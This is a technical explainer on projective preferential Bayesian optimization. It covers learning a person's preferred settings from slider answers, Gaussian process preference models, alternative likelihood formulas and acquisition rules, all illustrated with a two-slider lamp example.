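# Learning a person's preferred settings by asking for the best point along one line at a time

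## The question put to the user, and the ideas it rests on

Projective preferential Bayesian optimization finds the settings a person likes best when they cannot write down a formula for their preferences. The system chooses a line through the space of possible settings, lets the person move along it, and asks where on the line the result is best. It builds a probabilistic model of the person's preferences from a series of these answers and uses the model to choose the next line. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* and tried it on placing a molecule on a copper surface. Similar methods adjust the colours of photographs and the look of rendered materials.

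A lamp with two sliders gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. One slider sets the brightness and the other the warmth (how yellow the light is), each from 0 to 1. A configuration is a choice of both values, written as a vector x = (brightness, warmth). The person who will read under the lamp has a favourite configuration, (0.6, 0.4), which the system does not know. The person would recognise the right light on seeing it but could not name the two numbers.

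### The projective query

Let f(x) be the person's utility: a number that is higher for configurations the person prefers, and that nobody ever observes directly. A projective query consists of a reference configuration x and a direction ξ. The person can reach the points αξ + x, where the number α fixes how far along the line they go, and the answer is the best α:

α* = argmax f(αξ + x), over all α for which αξ + x is still an allowed configuration.

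Mikkola and colleagues first write the definition with a minimum and then switch to maximising; nothing depends on the sign.

Suppose the utility for the lamp is f(x) = −(x₁ − 0.6)² − (x₂ − 0.4)², which peaks at the favourite and falls equally fast in every direction. A coordinate query changes only one dimension. With ξ = (1, 0) and x = (0, 0.2), warmth stays at 0.2 and α is the brightness. The utility along this line is −(α − 0.6)² − 0.04, so the person stops at α = 0.6, leaving the lamp at (0.6, 0.2), with the right brightness but the wrong warmth. A second coordinate query, with ξ = (0, 1) and x = (0.6, 0), gets the answer α = 0.4 and brings the lamp to the favourite. If the first reference configuration had been (0.3, 0.2), the person would have stopped at the same setting, but the answer would have been α = 0.3 out of a range from −0.3 to 0.7, because α measures the distance from the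 reference, not the reading on the slider.

Two questions are enough here only because the best brightness in this formula is the same at every warmth. In many real preferences, the best value of one dimension depends on the value of another, and questions that vary one dimension at a time can miss these interactions.

An oblique query changes two or more dimensions together in fixed proportion. With ξ = (1, 1) and x = (0, 0), one slider raises brightness and warmth equally. The utility along the line is −(α − 0.6)² − (α − 0.4)², which is highest at α = 0.5, so the person chooses (0.5, 0.5), a compromise that matches neither favourite value. If the reference moves to (0.2, 0), the points on the line become (0.2 + α, α), with α between 0 and 0.8. This line runs through the favourite, (0.6, 0.4), and the person chooses it at α = 0.4. One oblique answer can therefore replace two coordinate answers,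 provided that the system chooses a line through the favourite.

Mikkola and colleagues expect the mental burden on the user to grow with the number of dimensions that change at once, and in their molecule experiment they used only coordinate queries, in which the user adjusts one dimension while the others stay fixed. Each configuration had six dimensions, three for the molecule's position and three for its rotation, so in each query the user shifted or turned the molecule on a screen in one of six ways.

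### What a utility function takes for granted

Writing f(x) assumes that a person's likes and dislikes fit on a single scale, which requires their preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two configurations, the person can rank one above the other or call them tied. Transitivity means that someone who ranks lamp setting A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Without transitivity, a person could strictly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This would require f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that the two conditions, together with continuity of the preference, guarantee a continuous utility function that represents it.

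People break both conditions. Mikkola and colleagues discuss a user who has no view about one dimension and should answer "I do not know", but gives an arbitrary value instead. They consider this harmless because the model will remain uncertain along that dimension, which seems right if the arbitrary answers scatter. But a person who leaves the slider in the middle whenever they are unsure gives consistent answers, which look the same as a real preference for the middle. Mikkola and colleagues left to future work both an explicit "I do not know" option and a way of steering questions away from regions where the user has no view.

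### Why people compare and do not score

The most direct way to learn f would be to show the user a design, such as the lamp at (0.5, 0.5), and ask for a score out of ten. Koyama and Igarashi (2018), in *Computational Design with Crowds*, argue that a person who sees one design without knowing the alternatives gives an almost random score. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, add that people use the same scale differently, that each person's scale drifts over time, and that early examples anchor later scores. They also cite prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of human choice, as evidence that people judge differences better than absolute magnitudes. Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, point out that every design close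 to the optimum gets the top score, so scores no longer separate the best from the nearly best.

A pairwise comparison avoids these troubles by showing two configurations and asking which is better. People do not answer even this question with perfect consistency, and the standard way to allow for that goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone in 1927. In Thurstone's model the person perceives each option's utility with a random error added, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If both errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2σ, and the probability of choosing x over x′ is

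Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On the lamp, with σ = 0.1, compare (0.6, 0.5) with (0.6, 0.8). Their utilities are −0.01 and −0.16, the difference of 0.15 amounts to 1.06 standard deviations, and the person picks the better light about 86% of the time. Against (0.6, 0.6), whose utility is −0.04, the same light wins only about 58% of the time. Close calls come out nearly at random, and the model expects them to.

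Thurstone's model forces a choice between two options. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) argue that people often cannot tell two options apart, so they add a just-noticeable difference to the model. A person reports a tie when the perceived gap in utility is smaller than a threshold. In their simulations, this version clearly beat methods that force a choice once 10 to 20% of the comparisons were ties.

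Like a comparison, a projective query lets a person choose among alternatives without assigning a number to any of them. The person moves the brightness slider, sees the alternatives, and picks one. Koyama and Igarashi place the single slider between comparing two fixed options, which is easy but yields little information, and controlling every dimension at once, which would yield the optimum but is hard even for professional designers. Searching along one line is about as easy as a comparison but covers a continuous range. Mikkola and colleagues extend Thurstone's idea of random error to this case by adding a random error to the utility at every point on the line.

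### From a few answers to a belief about every configuration

A handful of answers touches only a few configurations, yet the system needs a prediction for all of them. It gets one by assuming, before the first question, that the utility is smooth. The usual vehicle is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Pick any finite set of configurations, and the process assigns their utilities a joint normal distribution. A rule called the kernel determines how strongly any two of these utilities go together, and Mikkola and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel. Up to a constant factor for the overall size of the utilities, this is

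k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²) ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two configurations and the length scale ℓ fixes what counts as near. With ℓ = 0.2 on the lamp, the utilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5) have a correlation of 0.88, so that news about one is nearly news about the other. For (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9) the correlation is 0.002, and whatever the system learns about the first leaves its belief about the second practically untouched.

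Suppose the system started from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and that it could observe the utility at (0.6, 0.4) directly and found it to be 1. In the updated belief, called the posterior, the expected utility at (0.6, 0.5) would rise to 0.88 and the standard deviation would shrink to 0.47. Both would stay the same around (0.1, 0.9), which is far from the observed point.

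Real answers contain only choices, not such readings, so the update uses Bayes' theorem. The posterior probability of a utility function is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the person's choices under that function. Functions that put (0.6, 0.5) above (0.6, 0.8) gain weight when the person prefers the first light, and the kernel extends the effect to points near either one. Brochu and colleagues give a one-dimensional toy example with five comparisons, in which 0.2 beats 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, while 0.35 beats 0.5 and 0.8 beats 0.7. Any function that agrees with all five must fall on both sides of 0.2 and be higher at 0.8 than at 0.7. Between those points the prior fills in a smooth curve, with more uncertainty where there are no comparisons.

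The smoothness assumption seems safe for a dimmer. Koyama and colleagues restrict their method to continuous settings whose visible effect also changes continuously, which rules out choices such as typeface. A smooth preference can have more than one peak, as when a person likes both a dim warm light and a bright cool one. The plain squared exponential kernel assumes more than smoothness, however. It uses one length scale for all dimensions, so a step of 0.1 in warmth counts exactly as much as a step of 0.1 in brightness. Brochu and colleagues call this "a little naive", and Erarslan and colleagues give each dimension its own length scale. Mikkola and colleagues use a single one throughout.

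Bayesian optimization chooses what to ask in a loop. It computes the posterior from the answers so far, uses it to pick the most promising question, puts that question to the person, adds the answer to the data, and repeats. The acquisition rule, which picks the question, has to balance exploitation (asking near configurations the model already predicts are good) against exploration (asking where its predictions are still uncertain). After the first answer about the lamp, (0.6, 0.2), the system might keep brightness at 0.6 and ask about warmth, or test whether the preferred brightness is still 0.6 under a much warmer light.

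The rule for choosing which options to compare greatly affects the number of questions needed. Brochu and colleagues asked users to find a target among 38 images of materials by repeatedly choosing the better of two, with 50 trials for each rule. Users needed 18.4 selections on average when pairs were drawn at random, and 17.9 when pairs were always chosen where the model was most uncertain. They needed 8.6 with expected improvement, which favours candidates by how far they might exceed the best one so far.

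### Where the method comes from

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined Thurstone's noisy comparisons with a Gaussian process prior, but they learned from a given set of comparisons and left the choice of new ones to future work. From 2007 onwards, Eric Brochu and co-workers built tools that used a designer's earlier choices to pick the next options to show, at first two rendered materials at a time and later a gallery of four animations. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, thought Brochu's rule selected pairs too greedily and could dwell too long on regions that already looked good. They modelled the outcome of every possible duel between two configurations and chose duels partly to explore. In the same year, Koyama and colleagues replaced the pair with a slider along a line from the best configuration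 so far to the one with the highest expected improvement. This line is usually oblique, and in their photo application it could change brightness, contrast, saturation and three colour balances at once. The projective method of 2020 generalised the question to a line with any reference and direction, so the system can choose between coordinate and oblique queries.

In *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020), Koyama, Sato and Goto widened the line to a plane of options. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) also builds a search plane for the user at each round. Menn, Kober and colleagues write in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) that pairwise comparison with a Gaussian process is still the standard model, and they count the slider and projective methods among the few attempts to reach high-dimensional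 problems. They also write that the projective method assumes preferences vary only within a low-dimensional subspace. This does not match the 2020 paper on that method, in which Mikkola and colleagues place their prior on the utility over all dimensions together and only the question is one-dimensional.

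## From a slider answer to a model of preferences

When the person stops the brightness slider, the system must convert the chosen setting into a likelihood. The formula it uses determines how much one answer can change the model, and published slider methods differ widely on this.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a brightness slider has only five notches and, with warmth fixed, a candidate utility function assigns them utilities of 0, 0.4, 1, 0.7 and 0.2. A person with these preferences should usually pick the third notch and rarely the first. How much better should the function score if the person picks the third notch than if they pick the first?

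### One answer read as many comparisons

Mikkola and colleagues apply Thurstone's noisy comparison to any two positions α and β on the line. Since ξ and x are fixed along the line, f(αξ + x) can be written as f(α). The random error is white noise, meaning that at every position it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and independent of the error at any other position, however close.

Hold the error at the chosen position at some value w. Then α beats β with probability

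1 − Φ( (f(β) − f(α) − w) / σ ).

The system does not know w, so it averages this expression over the normal distribution of w and gets

1 − [Φ*φ]( (f(β) − f(α)) / σ ),

where φ is the standard normal density and * stands for convolution, the operation that does the averaging. Mikkola and colleagues compute the convolution numerically, but it has a simple closed form. [Φ*φ](t) is the probability that two independent standard normal variables add up to less than t. Their sum has standard deviation √2, so [Φ*φ](t) = Φ(t/√2), and the result is Thurstone's formula for a single pairwise comparison.

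The probability that a rival position β beats the chosen position α is p(β) = Φ( (f(β) − f(α)) / (√2σ) ). When σ = 0.5 and the answer is "third", the four rivals' probabilities of beating the third position are 0.079, 0.198, 0.336 and 0.129.

The person has chosen α over every other position, so Mikkola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of winning each comparison, citing their independence:

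(1 − p(β₁)) × (1 − p(β₂)) × … × (1 − p(βₘ)).

They then let the number of rival positions grow without limit and interpret the product as a Volterra product integral, which is to multiplication what the ordinary integral is to addition. This gives the projective likelihood:

exp( −∫ [Φ*φ]( (f(β) − f(α)) / σ ) dβ ),

with the integral running over the whole line. For several answers the logarithms add up, so the log-likelihood of a data set is minus the sum of these integrals.

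With five notches, an average over the four rivals replaces the integral. For "third", the average of p is 0.185, which gives a score of exp(−0.185) = 0.83. For "first", the rivals win with probabilities 0.714, 0.921, 0.839 and 0.611, which average 0.771 and give a score of 0.46. The sensible answer therefore scores only 1.8 times as high as the worst possible one under the candidate function.

### Two gaps in the derivation

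That ratio looks too low for a person whose errors are half the size of the gap between the best and worst notch. The low value comes from two steps in the derivation. Mikkola and colleagues do not report the independent check that follows.

The comparisons are not independent, because they all share the error at the chosen position. If the person happens to overrate the third notch, it gains against all four rivals together. Once w is fixed the comparisons are independent, so the correct order is to multiply first and average over w afterwards. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, a paper on using slider answers to map what people mean by words such as "lavender", give the formula that results. With z = w/σ, the probability of choosing position i is

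∫ φ(z) ∏ Φ( (f(i) − f(j)) / σ + z ) dz,

where the product runs over all rivals j. For the five notches this comes to 0.55 for "third" and 0.026 for "first". Multiplying the averaged comparisons gives 0.43 and 0.0014. These values are too small because truly independent comparisons could end with no notch beating all the others. Over the five possible answers the products add up to only 0.61.

The derivation has a separate problem in taking the limit. A product integral needs factors of the form 1 − p(β)Δβ, where Δβ is the spacing between neighbouring positions. As the spacing shrinks, each factor approaches 1 and the product converges to exp(−∫p(β)dβ). The factors in the derivation contain no Δβ. Near the chosen point p is close to one half, so each additional position there roughly halves the product, which goes to zero under any continuous utility function. With a flat utility and 100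 rivals, the plain product is 2 to the power −100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, whereas the true chance of picking any given one of 101 equal positions is 1/101. The integral form therefore reweights the comparisons, counting each only in proportion to the length of line it represents.

The integral form exactly describes a process in which the person compares the answer with a random number of rivals scattered over the line, one on average for a line of length 1, with fresh errors at each comparison. If the number of rivals follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent random events), the probability that the answer loses to none of them is exp(−∫p(β)dβ). Mikkola and colleagues call a projective query "equivalent to infinite pairwise comparisons along a projection", but their formula gives it about the weight of one comparison.

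As the noise σ goes to zero, p(β) becomes 1 wherever the model ranks β above the chosen point and 0 wherever it ranks β below, so the log-likelihood becomes minus the share of the line that the model ranks above the answer. On a line of length 1, that share lies between 0 and 1, so a single answer can shift the odds between two utility functions by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. Shifting them by a factor of 100 takes at least five answers, even if each is as one-sided as possible. The same bound holds with noise, because p(β) stays between 0 and 1 for any σ. A smaller σ therefore cannot represent a person whose answers deserve more trust than this bound allows.

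Suppose the person stops the continuous brightness slider at 0.5. A symmetric utility function that peaks at 0.5 scores 1. If it peaks at 0.6 instead, every setting between 0.5 and 0.7, a fifth of the line, has higher utility than the answer, and the function scores exp(−0.2) = 0.82. If it peaks at 0.8, the whole upper half of the slider has higher utility than the answer, and the function still scores exp(−0.5) = 0.61.

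The bound also depends on the length of the line, and so on the units. In the molecule experiment the angles ran from 0 to 360 degrees, so if the integral were taken in degrees, one answer about rotation could shift the odds by a factor of e^360. Mikkola and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every dimension to run from 0 to 1 and dividing ξ by its largest component. They then treat every line as having length 1, which is correct for coordinate queries but not for every oblique one. For example, the lamp line through (0.2, 0) in direction (1, 1) allows α only from 0 to 0.8, so under the unsimplified integral an answer could shift the odds by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2.

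The projective likelihood is still useful, because it gives the highest score to functions that peak where the person stopped, which pushes the model in the right direction. Statisticians also deliberately shrink products of dependent comparisons, which would otherwise count the same evidence many times. If the person's hand slips, the cap ensures that the stray answer lowers the likelihood of the true utility function by at most a factor of e. But the cap makes careful answers count for no more than careless ones, and it leaves the posterior wider than a reliable person's answers would justify.

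### Fitting the utility function

The system combines the likelihood with the Gaussian process prior. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a main reason to use this prior is that it avoids the assumption, usual in older statistical work, that utility is linear in the attributes. This flexibility is almost essential for modeling slider answers. A linear utility rises, falls or stays level along any line, so its best point is always an end of the slider unless all points tie, and it cannot explain why someone would prefer 0.6 to both ends.

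The integral involves the utility at every point on the line, and the system cannot handle infinitely many unknowns. It therefore samples m positions β₁, …, βₘ and replaces the integral with the average of p over them. Mikkola and colleagues call these samples pseudo-observations, although the person never reports anything about them individually. The model needs a utility at each sample to compare with the utility of the chosen point. Each answer therefore adds m + 1 unknown utilities, one for the chosen point and one for each sample. With 24 answers, as in the molecule experiment, and 25 samples per answer (a number chosen for illustration), there would be 624 unknown utilities.

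Mikkola and colleagues draw the samples from a family of distributions that can change gradually from uniform to a bell curve, and concentrate them more closely around the answer as the number of queries grows. The formula they print still gives every sample the same weight, so concentrating the samples changes what it measures. If the answer is again 0.5, without noise, but the samples all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a utility that peaks at 0.6 ranks half the samples above the answer, and its score drops from 0.82 to 0.61. A utility that peaks at 0.8 also ranks half of them above the answer, and its score stays at 0.61. With concentrated samples, the likelihood penalizes small errors more heavily but no longer distinguishes them from large ones.

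The next step is to find the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the set of utilities with the highest posterior probability. If f is the list of all the unknown utilities and Σ the matrix of their prior covariances, which the kernel supplies, the estimate maximises

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f − (sum over all answers of the average p over that answer's samples).

The first term penalises utilities that are unlikely under the smooth prior, and the second adds a penalty for each rival that the model ranks close to or above an answer.

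A case with one answer and one sampled rival has only two unknowns and can be solved by hand. Suppose the two points are so far apart that the prior treats their utilities as unrelated, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let σ be 0.5. If d is the answer's utility minus the rival's, then by symmetry the two utilities must be d/2 and −d/2, and the quantity to maximise is −d²/4 − Φ(−d/0.71). It peaks at d = 0.70, so the answer gets a utility of 0.35 and the rival −0.35.

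The MAP estimate is a single best guess, so the system also needs a measure of its uncertainty. The exact posterior has no convenient form, so Mikkola and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate and with the same curvature there. The covariance of this distribution is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the likelihood penalty. In the two-point case, the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities falls from 1.41 before the answer to 1.01 after it. The standard deviation of their sum does not change, because raising both utilities by the same amount leaves every comparison as it was, and so no answer gives any information about their common level. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) fixes this level by setting the utility of one arbitrary point to zero.

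Finally, the system extends the estimate to configurations that lie on none of the lines. If K holds the prior covariances between the fitted points and the new configurations, the predicted utilities are KᵀΣ⁻¹f_MAP. In the two-point case, a new configuration whose utility has a correlation of 0.88 with that of the chosen point, and none with the rival's, gets a predicted utility of 0.88 × 0.35 = 0.31. The predictive covariance is

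Σ′ − Kᵀ(Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹K,

where Σ′ is the prior covariance of the new configurations. Strictly speaking Λ has no inverse, again because common shifts leave the likelihood unchanged, but the equivalent expression Λ(I + ΣΛ)⁻¹ for the middle factor avoids the difficulty.

Another weakness of the fit is that its posterior may have several peaks, unlike the posterior from pairwise comparisons. The log-likelihood of a single comparison is the logarithm of Φ, which is concave, so adding a Gaussian prior gives a posterior with one peak. The projective log-likelihood is minus an average of Φ itself, which is not concave. When a sample already ranks far above the answer, ranking it even higher adds almost nothing to the penalty, so an answer that contradicts earlier ones can lose nearly all its influence on the fit. If several peaks result, the Laplace approximation describes only the one that the optimiser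 happened to find. This is most likely to matter when a person answers inconsistently, which is also when the system most needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

### Comparing the answer with two anchors

Koyama and colleagues had a simpler way of scoring a slider answer in 2017. They treat it as a choice among three options: the chosen point and two anchors, which are the two configurations that the system joined to make the slider. (The system can stretch the slider by a quarter, so that the person need not feel awkward about choosing an end.) The likelihood comes from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing an option is

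exp(f(chosen)/s) / (sum of exp(f/s) over all the options).

The scale s has the same role as σ. A large s makes the three options about equally likely to be chosen, whatever their utilities, while with a small s the person almost always chooses the best one.

Suppose the anchors are the first and fifth notches, with utilities 0 and 0.2. With s = 0.5, the answer "third" scores 0.75, "fourth" 0.62 and "second" 0.47. Mikkola and colleagues describe the method as two pairwise comparisons per slider, which is nearly right. Multiplying the probabilities of two separate comparisons would give "third" 0.73 instead of 0.75, because the error at the chosen point would again count twice.

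Koyama and colleagues instead set s to 0.01. The score for any of the three inner notches is then within about two parts in a billion of 1, so the candidate function fits an answer of "second" as well as "third", even though it puts the third notch far higher. But if a function puts the chosen point 0.2 below an anchor, its score is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and one answer practically rules it out. In effect, the system treats it as certain that the chosen point is better than both anchors, but learns nothing about how it compares with the positions between them. Only the smoothness of the prior pulls the estimated peak towards the place where the person stopped.

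Koyama and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, including more points of the slider, in several versions. They saw no significant improvement in the optimization and kept the smallest set. This is some evidence that three points are enough to find a good configuration, since each new slider starts at the best point so far and gives the person another chance to correct the search. It is weaker evidence that three points are enough to learn the shape of the utility, which their test was not designed to measure.

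A fixed scale of 0.01 assumes near-perfect answers, and Koyama and colleagues relaxed that assumption when they put the questions to paid online workers. At least five workers adjust each slider, and the system takes the median of their positions as the answer. It then sets the scale to s = 0.01 × exp(50v), where v is the variance of the positions on a slider of width 1, so it relies less on an answer when the workers disagree. If they all agree, s stays at 0.01. The scale rises to only 0.016 when their positions have a standard deviation of 0.1, to 0.074 when the standard deviation is 0.2, and to about 0.65 when the positions are spread evenly over the whole slider. A single user who answers each query once provides no variance from which to set s this way.

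*Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (2019) builds on the slider method but sets s to 1 in all its experiments, a hundred times the slider method's value. On the five-notch lamp, that would lower the score of "third" against the two anchors from practically 1 to 0.55. The two values of s are comparable only if the utilities cover a similar range, because doubling both the utilities and s leaves every probability unchanged. Still, units alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference, which suggests that s was chosen more for convenience than from any measurement of how people answer.

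### The answer as a draw from the whole slider

Harrison and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to every position on the slider. They too add a random error to the utility at each position, but their errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, which is popular in models of choice because it resembles the normal distribution and makes the integral solvable. They fix the error at the chosen position, multiply the chances that each rival falls short, and only then average over that error, so the comparisons never have to be independent. The probability of choosing position i comes out as

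exp(f(i)/s) / (sum of exp(f(j)/s) over all positions j on the slider).

This is the softmax function (Harrison and colleagues write γ for 1/s). As the spacing between positions shrinks, the sum becomes an integral, and the answer becomes a draw from a probability density proportional to exp(f/s). The person is most likely to stop where the utility is highest, but is almost as likely to stop at nearby positions and will sometimes stop further away.

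For the lamp, the utility along the brightness slider is −(α − 0.6)² plus a constant. If we ignore the ends of the slider, the density is then a normal distribution centred on 0.6 with standard deviation √(s/2). The scale s therefore corresponds to the response scatter, the observable spread of a person's answers when the same projective query is repeated. A scatter of 0.1 corresponds to s = 0.02. If the person cared only a quarter as much about brightness, the scatter would double, because a given error would reduce utility less.

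With that scale, suppose again that the person stops at 0.5. A utility of this shape that peaks at 0.6 has 0.61 times the likelihood of one that peaks at 0.5, and one that peaks at 0.8 has about 0.01 times. The projective likelihood without noise gave 0.82 and 0.61. Softmax can thus nearly rule out a badly wrong utility function after one answer. But one slip of the hand can also nearly rule out the right function, unless s is large enough to allow for slips.

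The assumption that the errors are independent remains doubtful. Someone who misjudges the light at brightness 0.60 will probably misjudge it similarly at 0.61, and Harrison and colleagues point out that neighbouring positions are likely to share their noise. They suggest a model with correlated normal errors as future work. Independent normal errors also cause a problem on a fine slider. With a large number n of positions, the choice behaves roughly like a softmax with scale σ/√(2 ln n), which shrinks as n grows. The person would therefore become more reliable under this model merely because the slider had finer steps. With Gumbel errors, the density converges as the steps get finer.

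The softmax formula also assumes that the person has looked at every position. Harrison and colleagues expect little harm when the person hasn't, because people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between the positions they have tried. That is plausible for a lamp, where a quick sweep of the slider shows every setting, but less plausible for a preference with two separate peaks, where a person may settle on the first without reaching the second.

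### How reliable each formula takes the person to be

The table gives the scores of all five possible answers on the notched slider. The third row shows the projective scores divided by their total, so that they add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Projective likelihood, σ = 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.586 | 0.831 | 0.705 | 0.518 |
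| The same, divided by the total | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.227 | 0.167 |
| Softmax, s = 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.457 | 0.251 | 0.092 |
| Normal errors with one shared error at the answer, σ = 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.109 | 0.549 | 0.262 | 0.055 |

Only the ratios between scores matter for learning, so the projective score of 0.83 for "third" does not indicate more confidence than softmax's 0.46. Softmax makes the best notch 7.4 times as likely as the worst, while the projective likelihood makes it 1.8 times as likely. The ratio is 21 in the last row, which assumes the same normal errors as the projective likelihood but computes the resulting probabilities correctly. This is higher than the softmax ratio partly because softmax assumes Gumbel errors, which at scale 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.64 rather than 0.5.

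Dividing by the total hardly distorts the projective likelihood, because on a continuous line of length 1 the total always lies between 0.607 (for a flat utility) and 0.632 (for a utility without ties and a person without noise). After this division, the formula describes a surprisingly unreliable person. Even with σ = 0, the answer would fall in the better half of the line only 62% of the time and in the best tenth 15% of the time. Guessing at random would give 50% and 10%.

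Koyama and colleagues' setting of 0.01 goes to the other extreme for the comparisons it includes, because it leaves practically no chance that a person would choose a point visibly worse than an anchor. Softmax can represent either kind of person, depending on s, so it is the best of the three at describing how someone answers if the system has a sensible value for s. The system could get one by asking the same projective query a few times, but this would use up questions that could have explored new lines.

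## Choosing the next line to ask about

For each projective query, the system must choose a direction ξ and a reference configuration x. Brightness sliders at warmth 0.2 and warmth 0.8 have the same direction but different references, and the person may answer them differently. Choosing a line in D dimensions means setting 2D − 2 free numbers, half for its direction and half for its position. That makes 2 for the lamp, 10 for the molecule and 38 for a 20-dimensional design.

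### Expected improvement along a line

Bayesian optimization often scores a single configuration by its expected improvement, the average amount by which its utility would exceed the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Mikkola and colleagues extend the score to a whole line by assuming that the person will find the line's best point:

EI(ξ, x) = E[ max{ max_α f(αξ + x) − μ*, 0 } ].

Here μ* is the highest expected utility that the model assigns to any configuration, and E averages over the utility functions in the posterior. The inner maximum over α stands for the person's answer. The system estimates the score by sampling:

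1. From the answers so far, compute the matrix (Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹, which the predictive covariance requires.
2. Draw J positions on the candidate line.
3. Draw utilities for all J positions together from the posterior, which gives one plausible utility function along the line.
4. Record the highest of these J utilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are K recorded values. Subtract μ* from each, replace negative results with zero, and take the average.

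The table works through three made-up lines with K = 4 and μ* = 0.5.

| | Highest utility in each draw | Average | Expected improvement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.073 |
| Line B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Line C | −0.9, 0.5, −0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.325 |

Line B has the highest average but almost certainly offers only a small gain. Line A has the highest expected improvement because it might offer a large gain, and this measure doesn't account for how bad the line could turn out to be.

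The calculation takes a lot of computing time, which grows as N³m³ + KN²m²J + KNmJ² + KJ³ for N answers and m sampled rivals per answer. The first term comes from inverting the matrix in step 1, which takes time cubic in the number of data points. At a fixed m, going from 24 answers to 100 makes the inversion take about 72 times as long. The matrix does not depend on the candidate line, so the system can compute it once per round, but it must repeat the other steps for every line it considers. Mikkola and colleagues search for the best line with a second Bayesian optimization inside the first.

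The search is simpler for coordinate queries. The system averages each dimension's expected improvement over all reference configurations and picks the dimension with the highest average. It then uses either the model's best guess or a random configuration as the reference. The molecule experiment used this version.

One weakness of the formula is that it counts improvements that the person's answer may not reveal. Measuring a configuration directly shows whether it beats the old best, but a projective answer only ranks the points on one line against each other. If the line misses the current best guess, the person never compares that guess with the point they choose, and the system must infer which is better from the smoothness of the prior. This is a reason to favour lines that pass through the best guess, though Mikkola and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

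### Exploitation, exploration and coordinate descent

Pure exploitation sends the line through the best guess, x*, which is the configuration with the highest expected utility. The rule requires ξ + x = x*, so the person reaches x* at α = 1. Many lines satisfy this. If x* is (0.6, 0.4) on the lamp, then ξ = (0.6, 0) with x = (0, 0.4) gives a brightness slider, while ξ = (0.6, 0.4) with x = (0, 0) gives a slider that changes both settings.

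Pure exploration picks the line whose highest utility is most uncertain, by maximising the variance of max_α f(αξ + x). In the table, it would choose line C, which gave no improvement in any of the four draws. Mikkola and colleagues include both rules mainly as baselines.

The fourth rule, preferential coordinate descent, goes through the dimensions in a fixed cycle. On the lamp, it asks about brightness, then warmth, then brightness again, each time holding the other dimension at the model's best guess. Ordinary coordinate descent keeps only its current position, but the preferential version refits the Gaussian process after every answer, so an answer about warmth can also shift the brightness of the best guess. It also takes less computation than expected improvement, because the system only has to find the best guess, x*, and doesn't score candidate lines.

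Mikkola and colleagues support the rule with a theorem that coordinate descent reaches the global optimum if the function is pseudoconvex with a continuous gradient and the space of configurations is suitably regular. Every local minimum of a differentiable pseudoconvex function is also global. This condition is demanding, and a person who likes both a dim warm light and a bright cool one breaks the corresponding condition for utilities. Mikkola and colleagues also expect the rule to do worse in high dimensions, because it excludes directions between the axes.

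### The 2020 simulations

Mikkola and colleagues compared seven methods on four standard test functions, with a computer answering in place of a person. Five methods used projective queries, four choosing the line by the rules above and one choosing it at random. The other two used the pairwise method that González and colleagues published in 2017, one with random pairs and the other with a variant of that method's own rule, duelling-Thompson sampling, which chooses pairs using functions drawn from the posterior.

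Each projective run began with one coordinate query per dimension, at random reference configurations. Each method was limited to 100 questions in total. Mikkola and colleagues averaged the projective results over 25 random starts and the pairwise results over 100. After each question, they recorded the true function value at the method's best guess. They added only a small Gaussian error to the function values.

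| Test function | Dimensions | Questions per dimension | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hump camel | 2 | 50 | Coordinate descent |
| Hartmann | 6 | about 17 | Coordinate descent |
| Levy | 10 | 10 | Coordinate descent |
| Ackley | 20 | 5 | Expected improvement |

All five projective methods clearly beat both pairwise methods. Even when both kinds of question were chosen at random, projective queries did much better than pairs, so most of that gap must come from the type of question and the model behind it. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that projective queries are preferable for optimization whenever a person can answer them. They still describe the method as a complement to pairwise comparison, which may suit users better when there are few dimensions.

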